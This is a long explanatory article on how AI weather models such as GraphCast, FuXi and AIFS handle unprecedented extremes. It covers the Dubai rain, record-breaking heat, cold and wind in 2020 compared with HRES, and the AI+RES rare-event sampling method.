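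FuXi forecast only about 25 millimetres five days ahead but 44 one day ahead. The one-day forecast exceeded the local maximum in the training data, so FuXi was evidently able to forecast locally unprecedented rain. Sun and colleagues largely attribute the weak five-day forecast to smoothing. Neural networks learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, a tendency called spectral bias. Training on squared error makes this worse, because a sharp band of rain forecast in slightly the wrong place is penalized twice, once where it was forecast and once where it fell, while a blurred band is penalized less. FuXi's developers had tuned it to keep such errors low up to 15 days ahead, and its forecasts lose much more detail with lead time than GraphCast's.

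Matching ERA5 is easier than matching the rain on the ground. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 millimetres in 24 hours at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth of rain. The European Centre's estimate, drawn from very short physics-based forecasts, was 48 millimetres for Dubai but more than 160 further south. Sun and colleagues acknowledge ERA5's known weaknesses in rainfall but consider it the right standard for testing what a model learned from it.

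The storm was also unusually predictable. Large-scale weather drove it, and the average of the IFS ensemble pointed to extreme rain about ten days ahead. From then on, that average stayed at or above the highest value in 1,800 reference forecasts for the same time of year. AIFS began to show extreme rain one to two days later, as did an early ensemble version of it in forecasts made after the event. Sun and colleagues did not evaluate any physics-based forecasts. The Dubai storm is therefore a good example of AI models forecasting a local record, but it gives no reason to prefer them to the physics-based ensemble.

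### Did the skill come from other regions?

GraphCast and AIFS could have succeeded either by extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai or by learning from equally strong storms elsewhere.

The Dubai rain came from a midlatitude cyclone, so Sun and colleagues searched ERA5 for similar storms, using a program that tracks low-pressure centres. They discarded any centre within 500 kilometres of a recorded tropical cyclone. From the rest, they kept storms between November and April that had brought more than 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours somewhere within 1,500 kilometres of the centre. They found many such storms between 20°N and 50°N, the wettest with 126 millimetres. Some had moisture flows as strong as those in the Dubai storm. The models therefore had similar storms to learn from, although the search doesn't show that they learned from them.

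The researchers then looked at which parts of the global map influence a Dubai forecast. They calculated the derivative

∂P / ∂X

where P is the rain forecast six hours ahead at the wettest cell near Dubai and X stands for all the input values around the globe. Where the derivative is large, a small change in the input would noticeably alter the forecast. The pattern of these values is the model's effective receptive field. GraphCast relied mainly on nearby weather, but its field extended around the globe. The field of AIFS stretched along a band of latitudes. For most of the variables they examined, the influence reached from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. Sound travels only about 6,500 kilometres in six hours and the fastest jet-stream winds about 2,150, so much of this influence cannot be physical.

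Sun and colleagues argue that such wide fields would have let the models draw on storms elsewhere when learning to forecast rain in Dubai. They concede that a wide field need not mean a model has learned from other regions, and the connection is in fact loose. The derivative measures how today's weather over the Pacific affects today's forecast for Dubai. Translocation would mean that training on a past storm over Florida changed the network's adjustable numbers in a way that now improves forecasts for Dubai. A network with a purely local field could do that too, as long as it used the same numbers for every part of the map.

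An earlier version of the paper, which covered only GraphCast and FuXi, relied on these arguments and the cyclone results. The revised version adds an experiment in which the researchers continued training GraphCast on data from 2008 to 2017, after capping the rain in similar storms outside a five-degree box around Dubai. The cap was 15 millimetres in six hours, or 30 in twelve, slightly below Dubai's previous maximum. If GraphCast had learned about Dubai's rain only from Dubai, its forecasts there should have changed little. The cap had a large effect on the model's rainfall across the northern midlatitudes as a whole. The effect in the tropics was small, which fits the idea that the model applies what it learns only to storms of a similar kind. Sun and colleagues interpret the experiment as support for translocation.

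The capping experiment is better evidence than the receptive fields because it changes the training data, but capping the rain is different from removing the storms. If GraphCast had learned from weak storms that rain increases with the flow of moisture, and had continued that relationship to Dubai's record flow, it would have been extrapolating. The capped data contain storms with enormous moisture flows and only 30 millimetres of rain, so training on them would break that relationship and weaken the Dubai forecast as well. The experiment can therefore show that storms in one region affect forecasts in another, but not that GraphCast needed strong storms elsewhere to forecast the Dubai rain correctly.

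### The evidence against extrapolation

Sun and colleagues also looked for signs that GraphCast can forecast more rain than its training would suggest. They took the five wettest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, which peaked at about 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours, below the training maximum of 126. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres, including less than 60 for a storm over Florida in December 2023. The researchers reason that a model that underestimates storms within its training range is unlikely to extrapolate beyond it.

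The five storms are a poor test of whether GraphCast could have forecast the Dubai rain by extrapolating. The researchers chose them because their rain turned out to be extreme, and forecasts made days ahead tend to fall short in such cases whatever the method. Smoothing also lowers the peaks, and Sun and colleagues accept that it could have hidden some ability to extrapolate. Most importantly, the storms involve a different range of rainfall. GraphCast forecast just over 50 millimetres for Dubai, an amount it also produces for storms elsewhere. That is consistent with translocation, but even though the model failed to reach 90 millimetres in Florida, it might still have been able to go from 33 to 50 in Dubai without learning from other regions.

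To test whether GraphCast relied on translocation or extrapolation, researchers would have to train it from scratch on data that excludes comparably wet storms of this type outside the Dubai region. They would train a second version with the same amount of data removed at random but those storms kept. If only the second version forecast the Dubai rain, translocation would explain the forecast. If both did, the model must be able to extrapolate. Sun and colleagues say that an unambiguous demonstration requires this kind of retraining, which they did not attempt because it takes a great deal of computation for GraphCast and AIFS.

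For cyclones, the noTC, noWP, noNA and Rand models together come very close to this experiment. The evidence for translocation is therefore strong for FourCastNet and tropical cyclones, despite the small number of storms. For Dubai, translocation is a reasonable inference, based mostly on analogy. The press release says the researchers reached the same conclusion from the Dubai rain, without mentioning this difference in evidence. Messori and colleagues are more careful, writing that generalization across regions "may succeed" when good analogues exist elsewhere.

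If the inference is right, the greatest benefit may be in places with few rainfall measurements, and Sun and colleagues mention Africa specifically. A model could forecast a storm there unlike any in the local record, provided that its training data include storms of the same kind from elsewhere that were at least as strong.

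## The record study: heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020

The Dubai storm was a single event, and how well AI models seem to forecast extremes has often depended on the event. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues contrast the 2021 North American winter storm, which AI models forecast well, with that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave, which HRES forecast better. To avoid relying on single cases, the Geneva–Karlsruhe group collected every local record of heat, cold and wind in a year, about 249,000 for 2020, and measured how far each model's forecasts were from what happened.

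### What counts as a record

In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the heat threshold for grid cell s and calendar month m is

r(s, m) = max x(s, t), over all training times t in month m

where x(s, t) is the temperature two metres above the ground in that cell at time t. The training times are the four ERA5 maps they used for each day from 1979 to 2017, at midnight, 6 am, noon and 6 pm universal time (UTC). A temperature in the test year is a record-breaking event if

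x(s, t) > r(s, m(t))

where m(t) is the month that contains t. For cold records, the minimum replaces the maximum and the inequality is reversed. Wind records use the wind speed ten metres above the ground.

The paper illustrates the rule with a cell at 37.5°N, 121°W, in California's Central Valley. Its August threshold is the highest of 4,836 temperatures (39 years of 31 days, four times a day). The test uses only midnight and noon UTC, so August 2020 has 62 temperatures that could exceed the threshold. Midnight UTC is 5 p.m. there in August. The paper plots the actual temperatures without listing them, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the threshold is 41.0 °C and the 5 p.m. temperatures on three successive days are 41.8, 43.0 and 41.5 °C. All three count as records, with margins of 0.8, 2.0 and 0.5 °C, because the threshold stays at 41.0 °C even after a higher temperature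 occurs.

In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records outnumbered cold ones by about five to one, as expected in a warming climate. There were about two heat records for every three land cells, but they were spread very unevenly. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, a preprint by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), includes a map on which some cells have more than 15. A long heatwave, such as the one in Siberia in early 2020, can break the same monthly threshold day after day over a huge area.

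The researchers left out Antarctica because some AI models behave strangely there. They counted a cell as land if land covered more than half of it.

### The forecasts

The team took forecasts from WeatherBench 2, a public archive for comparing weather models, rather than running the models themselves. The archive had GraphCast forecasts only for 2018 and 2020 and FuXi forecasts only for 2020, so the main comparison covers GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES in 2020.

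They also tested operational variants of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, set up to run on the data a weather service has when it issues a forecast. Google DeepMind had further trained the GraphCast variant on HRES-fc0, the starting states of HRES forecasts, while the Pangu-Weather variant had no such training.

To measure errors on records, Zhang and colleagues used the usual root mean square error but restricted it to forecasts whose target was a record:

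I(τ) = { (s, t₀) : a record occurred in cell s at time t₀ + τ }

Here t₀ is the start of the forecast and τ is the lead time. If a cell broke its record at midnight UTC on 17 August, the two-day error includes the cell's forecast from midnight UTC on 15 August. The calculation leaves out times when the cell did not break its record, so predicting a record that never happens does not increase a model's error. Statisticians call this distortion the forecaster's dilemma, and it is one reason the team also tested how well the models forecast whether a record would occur.

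### The ranking reverses on records

Over all land cells and days of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three AI models forecast wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after about day five.

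Zhang and colleagues plot these errors as curves without printing the values, but the scales show their approximate size. Over ten days of lead time, the scale for temperature errors runs from about 1 to 4 kelvin (K) for all cases, from 1 to 8 K for heat records and up to 10 K for cold records. A difference of 1 K equals a difference of 1 degree Celsius. The scale for wind errors runs from 0.6 to 1.8 metres per second for all cases and from 1 to 7 metres per second for records.

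A later group, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), revisited the 2020 comparison in *Beyond the record* and reported exact figures. They used a much coarser grid of 1.5 degrees and took their thresholds from 1979 to 2019, so their study is not an exact replication. The table shows their two-day forecast errors. Records are taken from ERA5, and each model is checked against its usual reference (ERA5 for the AI models, HRES-fc0 for HRES).

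| Two-day forecasts for 2020 | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, all cases (K) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Heat records (K) | 0.87 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Cold records (K) | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Wind, all cases (m/s) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Wind records (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |

The four models perform almost equally well over all cases, but the AI models' errors are larger than those of HRES by 63 to 70 per cent on heat records, 53 to 81 per cent on cold records and 29 to 37 per cent on wind records. HRES is still more accurate on wind records when all four models are checked against the same data, but its advantage on temperature records depends on which dataset is used to check the forecasts.

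The size of the gap at short lead times helps identify its cause. Ten days ahead, the weather could develop in many ways, so a model that forecasts the average of them will miss most extremes even if it has learned the atmosphere's behaviour perfectly. Two days ahead, and especially at twelve hours, there is much less uncertainty to average over. Zhang and colleagues point out that the AI models still forecast records poorly at these lead times, and attribute this to the models learning from past weather rather than solving physical equations.

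### Errors that grow with the margin

A root mean square error does not show whether forecasts were too high or too low. For that, Zhang and colleagues calculated the bias, the weighted average of forecast minus truth. Two forecasts with errors of +2 and −2 K have an RMSE of 2 K and no bias, while two with errors of −2 K have the same RMSE and a bias of −2 K. In general,

RMSE² = bias² + (spread of the errors around the bias)²

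so comparing the two measures shows how much of the error is systematic.

Over all of 2020, the models had only small biases, within about 0.3 K for temperature. But during record-breaking events, the AI models consistently underestimated the intensity of heat, cold and wind. They underestimated heat records in the tropics and at high latitudes, and in every season, although different weather causes heat records in different places. HRES's errors were more evenly split between overestimates and underestimates.

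The researchers then sorted the records by margin, starting with all of them, then keeping only those that beat the old mark by at least 1 K, then at least 2 K, and so on up to 6 K. As the margin rose, the AI models' errors grew almost linearly and their bias grew too, so most of the error was systematic. At a lead time of two days, the scale for heat errors runs from 2 to 5 K. The preprint's plots for other lead times reach about 3 K at twelve hours and 10 K at five days. Errors were larger for cold records, with a scale up to 10 K at two days. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. It underestimated the larger heat and wind records somewhat, but much less than the AI models did.

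Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if they had an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme value in the training data. Physics-based models have no such limit. A straight-line increase in error suggests a cap because, once the temperature passes it, each extra degree of heat adds a degree of error. For example, if a cell's old record is 40 °C and a model can never forecast more than 40.5 °C there, the forecast is 0.5 °C too low when the real temperature is 41 °C, 2.5 °C too low at 43 °C and 5.5 °C too low at 46 °C.

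However, the cap must be very soft. For heat records broken by at least 6 K, the scale of the bias plot ends at about −5 K, so even the most biased AI model's two-day forecasts were on average about 1 K or more above the old record. The models exceeded their local training maximum, but not by enough. The straight line alone also does not prove that the models are unable to extrapolate, because an average over possible outcomes can fall further short as the real event becomes more extreme.

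AI forecasts understate the worst events most, which is a problem for anyone who issues warnings from them. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology warns that authorities could issue alerts too late or not at all. In an interview for Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer called the result "not unexpected" and a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

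### Forecasting whether a record will fall

A forecast can be a degree too low and still correctly predict a record. For warnings, correctly predicting a record may be more useful than a small average error, so the researchers also checked whether each forecast exceeded the old record and whether the observed weather did.

Two measures describe the result: recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast, and precision, the share of forecast records that occurred. Both are needed because a model that forecast a record every day would have perfect recall but very low precision.

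Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models forecast far fewer records than occurred in ERA5, so their recall was low. HRES forecast about as many records as occurred in HRES-fc0, but slightly too many heat records at short lead times. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same pattern on the coarser grid. The table again shows two-day forecasts, with each model compared against its own reference data.

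| Two-day forecasts for 2020 | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records forecast per 100 that occurred | 134 | 50 | 61 | 60 |
| Heat: recall / precision (%) | 68 / 44 | 34 / 74 | 37 / 68 | 38 / 68 |
| Cold records forecast per 100 that occurred | 88 | 52 | 52 | 64 |
| Cold: recall / precision (%) | 46 / 61 | 32 / 66 | 31 / 60 | 37 / 56 |
| Wind records forecast per 100 that occurred | 87 | 45 | 50 | 41 |
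| Wind: recall / precision (%) | 43 / 50 | 22 / 62 | 22 / 50 | 24 / 70 |

HRES predicted about two-thirds of the heat records, and the AI models little more than a third. But when an AI model predicted a heat record, it was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for HRES. The AI models predicted records less often, which usually means fewer false alarms.

The models also differ in how the number of records they forecast changes with lead time. On the coarser grid, Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 1,096 wind records in FuXi's two-day forecasts and 38 in its ten-day forecasts. FuXi's cold records fell from 694 to 19, while Pangu-Weather's wind records rose slightly, from 1,344 to 1,452. A fixed cap at the training maximum would not explain FuXi's drop, since its training data are the same at every lead time. Smoothing better explains that part of the shortfall.

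To separate caution from a real inability to tell record days from other days, Zhang and colleagues shifted all the forecasts by varying amounts:

scaled forecast = forecast + gain × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much a model's 2020 forecasts varied within one month, in one cell and at one lead time. The researchers applied the same gain across the whole map, testing values from −1.5 to 1.5. Suppose the old record is 40 °C and the standard deviation is 3 K. A forecast of 39 °C predicts no record without a gain, but a gain of 0.5 raises it to 40.5 °C, which would be a record. The same gain raises a forecast of 37 °C to only 38.5 °C, which is still below the record, while a gain of 1.5 raises it to 41.5 °C, which is above it.

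A higher gain catches more records but also produces more false alarms. Plotting precision against recall for each gain gives a precision–recall curve. Using the standard deviation makes a single gain reasonable for the whole world, because a shift of 1 K is much more significant in the tropics, where temperatures vary little, than in Siberia. If the distributions of possible outcomes differ only in their centre and width, a fixed gain corresponds to the same percentile everywhere.

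Zhang and colleagues found that HRES had a better precision-recall curve for heat, cold and wind at all the lead times they compared, with higher precision at the same recall. The results were similar against all three AI models, whereas GraphCast's developers had found it better than physics-based forecasts on more moderate extremes. If an AI model's only fault were that its forecasts were too mild by the same number of standard deviations everywhere, some gain would correct it, and its curve could be as good as that of HRES. The results therefore suggest that the AI models were also worse at identifying which days would bring records.

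The choice of reference data may overstate HRES's skill here, especially for wind. HRES-fc0 contains six times as many wind records as ERA5. The top class on the preprint's map covers cells with 50 to 700 records each, in a year with only 732 test times. A cell near the upper end of that range exceeds the ERA5 threshold on most days because the two datasets differ there permanently. HRES can easily forecast such "records" because its forecasts differ from ERA5 in the same way.

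### Mistakes in common

The researchers also coded each forecast as one (record) or zero (no record), did the same for the reference data, and calculated the correlation between the two. In the preprint, HRES's two-day heat forecasts have a correlation of 0.60 with its reference data, compared with 0.49 to 0.51 for the AI models. The gap is wider for cold (0.65 against 0.36 to 0.43) and wider still for wind (0.56 against 0.21 to 0.31).

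The AI models' heat forecasts agreed with each other more closely than with the weather, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to make mistakes on the same events, perhaps because of biases they learned from the same training data.

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather share many mistakes. The correlation between them is 0.61. Any two good forecasts will resemble each other, but if these models made their mistakes independently, the correlation would be only about 0.25, the product of their correlations with the truth (0.51 and 0.49). Consulting several AI models of this kind therefore gives less protection against a missed record than it would if their mistakes were independent.

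Shared training data are only one possible cause of the shared mistakes. All three models start from the same ERA5 map, and an error in that map could cause errors in all their forecasts. Some weather developments are also hard for any model to predict. The operational forecasts help to separate these causes. HRES, a physics-based model, and the operational GraphCast, an AI model, share some mistakes. Their heat forecasts have a correlation of 0.47 in the preprint, compared with the 0.31 expected if their mistakes were independent. The two operational AI models share more, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with an expected 0.20. AI models may therefore also have a specific weakness, which could come from their data or from the way they learn.

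### Did the result depend on the choices?

Zhang and colleagues repeated the intensity comparison in several ways, and HRES kept its lead on records in each.

The researchers first repeated the test with a different year. The Pacific moved from La Niña to El Niño in 2018 and the opposite way in 2020. These swings strongly affect where heat records occur, especially in the tropics, so the two years provide rather different samples. The researchers also split 2020 by season and region. The ranking of the models stayed the same, although the size of the errors varied a great deal. The preprint's scale for heat records reaches 4 K in the tropics and 12 K in the southern midlatitudes and beyond.

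Under monthly thresholds, a hot 1 September is compared only with past Septembers, although 31 August may often have been hotter. To remove this effect, the team compared each day with the 31-day period centred on it. That left 90,471 heat records and 18,054 cold records, little more than half the original numbers. About 70 per cent of these also broke the monthly threshold, so only about two in five of the original temperature records were records for the time of year. HRES still outperformed the AI models on the new set, so its advantage does not depend on the records that were excluded.

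The time of day also affects which places appear in the study. The record thresholds draw on all four daily times, but the main test uses only midnight and noon UTC, and it includes few or no records in South America, Southeast Asia or Australia. Local time probably explains much of this for heat. In eastern Brazil, midnight and noon UTC are 9 pm and 9 am, and a temperature at those hours must exceed the hottest mid-afternoon temperatures since 1979 to count as a record. When the researchers tested 6 am and 6 pm UTC instead, more records appeared in these regions, and HRES again had the smaller errors at almost all lead times.

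In a heatwave, one cell can contribute a record on many successive days, so the team also kept only the largest exceedance in each cell and month. This made little difference. They also compared HRES with the operational AI models on records defined by HRES-fc0, using the same ground truth for all. That set contained 170,136 heat records, 109,155 cold records and far more wind records, and HRES had smaller errors on all three. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, they then selected cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better there too, although the set was much smaller.

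These checks show that the ranking does not depend on one season, region or definition of a record. But most of them reuse the same forecasts for 2020, so together they provide less evidence than the same number of independent checks would.

### Records that GraphCast had trained on

The 2020 records are not necessarily beyond GraphCast's training data, although Zhang and colleagues describe the records in their introduction as beyond the training data of every model they consider. They explain in their methods that the version of GraphCast used for the 2020 forecasts trained on data up to 2019, while the record thresholds use data only up to 2017. Suppose a cell's highest July temperature up to 2017 was 38 °C, and it reached 41 °C in 2019 and 39 °C in 2020. The study would count the 39 °C as a record, although GraphCast had trained on a higher value from the same cell and month.

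The extra data does not undermine the comparison with HRES, since it could only have helped GraphCast. The 2018 test avoids the problem because that version's training ended in 2017, and Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid it for 2020 by setting their thresholds with data up to 2019. But the extra data makes some of GraphCast's errors weaker evidence that the model failed to extrapolate.

The operational GraphCast poses the same difficulty more clearly, because its extra training used HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. The model had therefore trained on the records in the test, yet HRES still beat it, and its errors also grew with the margin by which records were broken. Novelty cannot fully explain these results. A few years of extra training may have been too little to change what the model had learned from four decades of ERA5, or the cause may have been smoothing,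 which affects familiar extremes too.

### What the test left out

Zhang and colleagues did not test rainfall, because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases and depend heavily on resolution. This is a serious omission for a study of dangerous weather. Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University told Tandon that extreme rainfall is hard to model and observe, and called it an important subject for further research.

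The study also tests only two years. The researchers expect their results to hold for more recent years because AI models tend to do worse the further the test year is from their training period. This reasoning is sound for the same models, but it doesn't apply to later models trained on newer data.

One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells at once, and the study counts each of them separately, a statistical problem that the checks did not solve. The 95 per cent confidence bands in the plots rely on a large-sample approximation, and the researchers obtained similar bands by resampling the data. If these calculations treat neighbouring cells as independent, the bands are too narrow. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future work find ways to make the events spatially independent. They also suggest checking forecasts against weather station measurements, which would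 show whether HRES is closer to the real weather as well as to its own reference data.

Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who was not involved in the study, described its AI models to Tandon as an "older generation". Engelke agreed that newer probabilistic models need testing. Access is an obstacle. Zhang notes in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) that large technology companies are developing some of the most recent models and have not made them public.

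## Remedies: simulating rare events and retraining on them

When a machine-learning model does badly on rare cases, developers usually give errors on those cases a larger weight during training or repeat the cases more often. In a training set of 10,000 ordinary weather maps and ten maps of violent storms, a weight of 1,000 on each storm map gives the storms as much influence as all the ordinary weather. Neither method works if the training set contains no violent storms, because there is nothing to weight or repeat.

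In the cyclone experiment, giving extra weight to the strongest remaining storms might even have done harm. Too large a share of the storms in the noTC data stopped strengthening near 988 hPa, and emphasizing them would have reinforced that false pattern.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting*, describe resampling and reweighting, which give rare events more emphasis in training, as ineffective when the imbalance is extreme. They used 438 extreme samples to adjust Baguan, an AI weather model from Alibaba. The adjustment changes Baguan's forecasts only when internal patterns linked to its past failures are active. Its average error for typhoon pressure three days ahead fell by 9.3 per cent, and its error for near-surface wind fell by 4.8 per cent. Baguan had already trained on ERA5, which includes many typhoons, so this test shows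 only that a model can get somewhat better at forecasting a kind of event already in its training data.

Examples of gray swans have to come from outside the historical record. A physics-based model can generate them, but waiting for them to occur by chance takes a lot of computing. An event with a 1 per cent chance each year has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 simulated years. According to *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather*, accurate sampling requires a simulation at least ten times as long as the return period, which is the average time between events. A once-in-1,000-years heatwave would therefore need at least 10,000 simulated years, far more than anyone can run with a detailed climate model.

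### How AI+RES works

To simulate rare events with less computation, the Chicago–New York group and researchers in Paris, including Freddy Bouchet of the École Normale Supérieure, developed a method called AI+RES (RES stands for rare-event sampling). The researchers start many runs of a physics-based model from almost the same state and pause them at set times. An AI model then quickly forecasts how each run will continue. The algorithm copies the runs that seem to be heading for the rare event and drops many of the others. It changes each copy very slightly, since identical copies would produce identical weather, and then restarts the physics-based model.

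The copying makes rare events too common, so the algorithm has to correct for it. In an invented example, there are 100 runs, ten days before a possible heatwave. The AI forecasts look promising for 20 runs and unpromising for 80. The true chance of an extreme heatwave is 5 per cent for a promising run and 0.25 per cent for an unpromising one. Without copying, the 100 runs would produce 1.2 extreme heatwaves on average, one from the promising runs and 0.2 from the rest, so the true probability is 1.2 per cent.

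The algorithm gives each promising run a weight of 6 and each of the others a weight of 1. The average weight is 2, so it splits each promising run into three (6/2) and keeps a random half (1/2) of the others. This again gives 100 runs, 60 promising and 40 not. They produce 3.1 extreme heatwaves on average, 3 from the promising runs and 0.1 from the rest. Each heatwave in a promising run then counts as one-third of a heatwave, and each one in the other runs counts as two. The total is still 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, but the estimate is based on more than twice as many heatwaves.

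In general, the estimated probability that the heat A exceeds some level a is

P(A > a) ≈ (w̄ / N) · Σ exp(−Vᵢ), summed over the runs with Aᵢ > a

where N is the number of runs, exp(Vᵢ) is the weight of run i at the last selection, and w̄ is the average weight. In the example, exp(V) is 6 or 1 and w̄ is 2. The researchers set V to a constant times the number of standard deviations by which a run's forecast heat exceeds the average. Their constant at the first selection was 1.6, so a run one standard deviation hotter than average got about five times as many copies as an average run.

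The AI forecasts determine only where the computing time goes, and the physics-based model produces every heatwave counted. If the AI model had picked the wrong 20 runs in the example, the estimate would still be right on average, but it would vary more from one experiment to the next because there would be fewer heatwaves to count.

Rare-event sampling predates AI weather models, but it used to rely on much cruder scores to choose which simulations to copy. Researchers studying hot summers copied the runs that were already hot, which works because a hot season needs lasting heat. Robin Noyelle of ETH Zurich, who used this approach as a doctoral student, explains in Physics World's *AI-enhanced rare-event sampling helps predict extreme weather* that it fails for short events because the weather pattern behind a week-long heatwave may not exist ten days earlier. In one AI+RES experiment, the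 algorithm made many copies of a run in which France was cool on 27 July, and the temperature then rose quickly. A score based on the current temperature would have favoured other runs.

### The heatwave test

The researchers tested the method in PlaSim, a simplified climate model with grid cells of 2.8 degrees (about 310 kilometres at the equator), constant carbon dioxide levels and sea temperatures that repeat every year. PlaSim takes so little computing power that they could also run it 50,000 times without any selection and check the method against the results. Amaury Lancelin, one of the two lead authors, told Physics World that without these runs they could not have known whether the method worked.

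To score the runs, the researchers trained an emulator, an AI model that imitates another model, on 100 years of PlaSim weather, using a design similar to Pangu-Weather's. Each experiment used 400 PlaSim runs starting on 2 July, and the target was the average temperature over nine grid cells in the week from 1 August. The algorithm selected runs ten days before that week, five days before it, and at its start. Each time, the emulator made 100 forecasts for every run, and the average of these forecasts was the run's score. The researchers did this for France and the US Midwest, repeating each experiment ten times.

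Every run covers one summer, so the return period in years is one divided by the probability. The table compares AI+RES with the alternatives.

| Method | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PlaSim without selection | 50,000 | Taken as the truth |
| PlaSim without selection | 400 | Accurate up to return periods of about 50 years |
| Rare-event sampling scored by current temperature | 400 | Finds almost no further increase in heat beyond about 100 years |
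| AI emulator alone | 50,000 | Wrong even for return periods of about ten years |
| Extreme-value statistics | 400 | Range includes the truth but is up to four times as wide as for AI+RES at about 10,000 years |
| AI+RES | 400 | Accurate up to 50,000 years |

The older sampling method is inaccurate, and its flat curve misleadingly suggests that heatwaves have an upper limit, which they do not have in PlaSim. The emulator gets the frequency of heatwaves wrong on its own, but combining it with the algorithm is useful because it still ranks runs well enough for the algorithm to select which ones to copy.

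For heatwaves with a return period of 10,000 years, AI+RES produced examples more than 100 times as efficiently as PlaSim without selection. At a factor of 100, 400 runs contain four such heatwaves on average, as many as 40,000 runs without selection. The gain in precision of the probability estimates also exceeded a factor of 100 for the Midwest. For France, it peaked at 25 for return periods of about 2,500 years and fell to 10 for the rarest heatwaves. The researchers attribute the drop to chance, since they measured precision from only ten repetitions. They suspect that the emulator does worse in France because it has no data on soil moisture, which strongly affects summer heat there.

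Physics World reports that AI+RES reduces computing by a factor of up to 1,000. That number probably comes from the paper's comparison of the longest return periods each method can estimate accurately with 400 runs, which are 50,000 years for AI+RES and 50 years for unguided simulation. For a given event, the reduction in computing is closer to a factor of 100.

All these figures leave out the computing time for the AI forecasts. That time was substantial in this test because PlaSim is already fast. The emulator, on one graphics processor, ran only about ten times faster than PlaSim on 64 processor cores. For each 37-day run, the emulator had to forecast about 3,600 days in total, which at that ratio takes roughly ten times as long as the run itself. With a detailed model that is 10,000 times slower than its emulator, the same forecasts would add only about 1 per cent to the computing time.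 The large savings therefore apply to slow, detailed models. The researchers designed the method for these models but have yet to demonstrate it on one.

The return periods also have a narrower meaning than usual, because all the runs in an experiment begin from the same state of the atmosphere on 2 July. For France, the researchers chose the state that had led to the hottest target week in the emulator's training data, while for the Midwest they picked one at random. "Once in 10,000 years" therefore means once in 10,000 summers with that atmospheric state on 2 July. The researchers could remove this condition by starting the runs in spring, early enough that the starting state no longer matters by August.

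Another limit is that copied runs share a history. Heatwaves with return periods of up to about 1,000 years came from a good variety of runs in both regions. For rarer heatwaves, the variety fell quickly in the Midwest, so the most extreme cases there may be closely related.

In PlaSim's 50,000 reference runs, extreme heat in France was typically preceded three days earlier by high pressure over the British Isles and low pressure over the Labrador Sea. The heatwaves simulated with AI+RES developed from the same pattern. The 400 unguided runs contained so few extreme heatwaves that their average showed a false signal north of Scandinavia. The researchers did not address whether PlaSim's rarest heatwaves resemble those in the real atmosphere.

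The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025. *Physical Review Letters* published it on 5 August 2026, according to the University of Chicago, almost four months after the April press release on the method.

### Estimating a risk and forecasting an event

AI+RES estimates how often a kind of event should happen, which can help an engineer decide how much heat a power grid must withstand. A forecaster deciding whether to issue a warning needs a model that starts from today's weather and gets the place, day and strength right. The press release, as carried by Smart Cities Dive, nonetheless presents the combination of AI and physics as proof that gray swans "can in fact be forecasted".

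Estimating the probability of an extreme event and forecasting one are closely related in principle, because a forecast can also be given as a probability. The heatwave test resembles a month-ahead forecast because all its runs start from the same state. The researchers suggest using AI+RES to estimate the chances of extreme outcomes in forecasts weeks or months ahead, but they have not tried this with real weather. To improve forecasts for the week ahead, they propose training the AI weather model on simulated gray swans.

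### "As few as five cases"

The press release says that retraining on "as few as five cases" of simulated extremes can substantially improve an AI model's ability to predict gray swans. The SIAM News article by Sun and colleagues, which the release publicized, does not include this result.

The closest published description is the abstract of Hassanzadeh's March 2026 talk to the American Physical Society, *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*. It reports that "just a few samples" from a physics-based model, with no number given, can be enough to retrain AI emulators to forecast gray swans accurately. The method is transfer learning, in which developers continue training an existing model on new data instead of training a new one from scratch.

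No full paper on the experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The AI+RES paper mentions producing training data only as a possible future use. *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather Extremes?* (Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues, April 2026) still listed retraining on extremes from rare-event sampling as a future step. So the few samples in Hassanzadeh's abstract may have come from a long PlaSim simulation and not from AI+RES.

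Without a paper, it is hard to know what counts as one of the five cases. If a case is a storm that lasts five days, five cases provide about 100 six-hourly maps. If the test events were no stronger than the five examples, the result would show that a model can learn from little data, which is useful but is not extrapolation. Retraining on a handful of disasters might also make a model predict disasters too often or forecast ordinary weather less accurately. Ren and colleagues developed their more selective method because ordinary retraining tends either to neglect the rare cases or to fit them and get worse at everything else.

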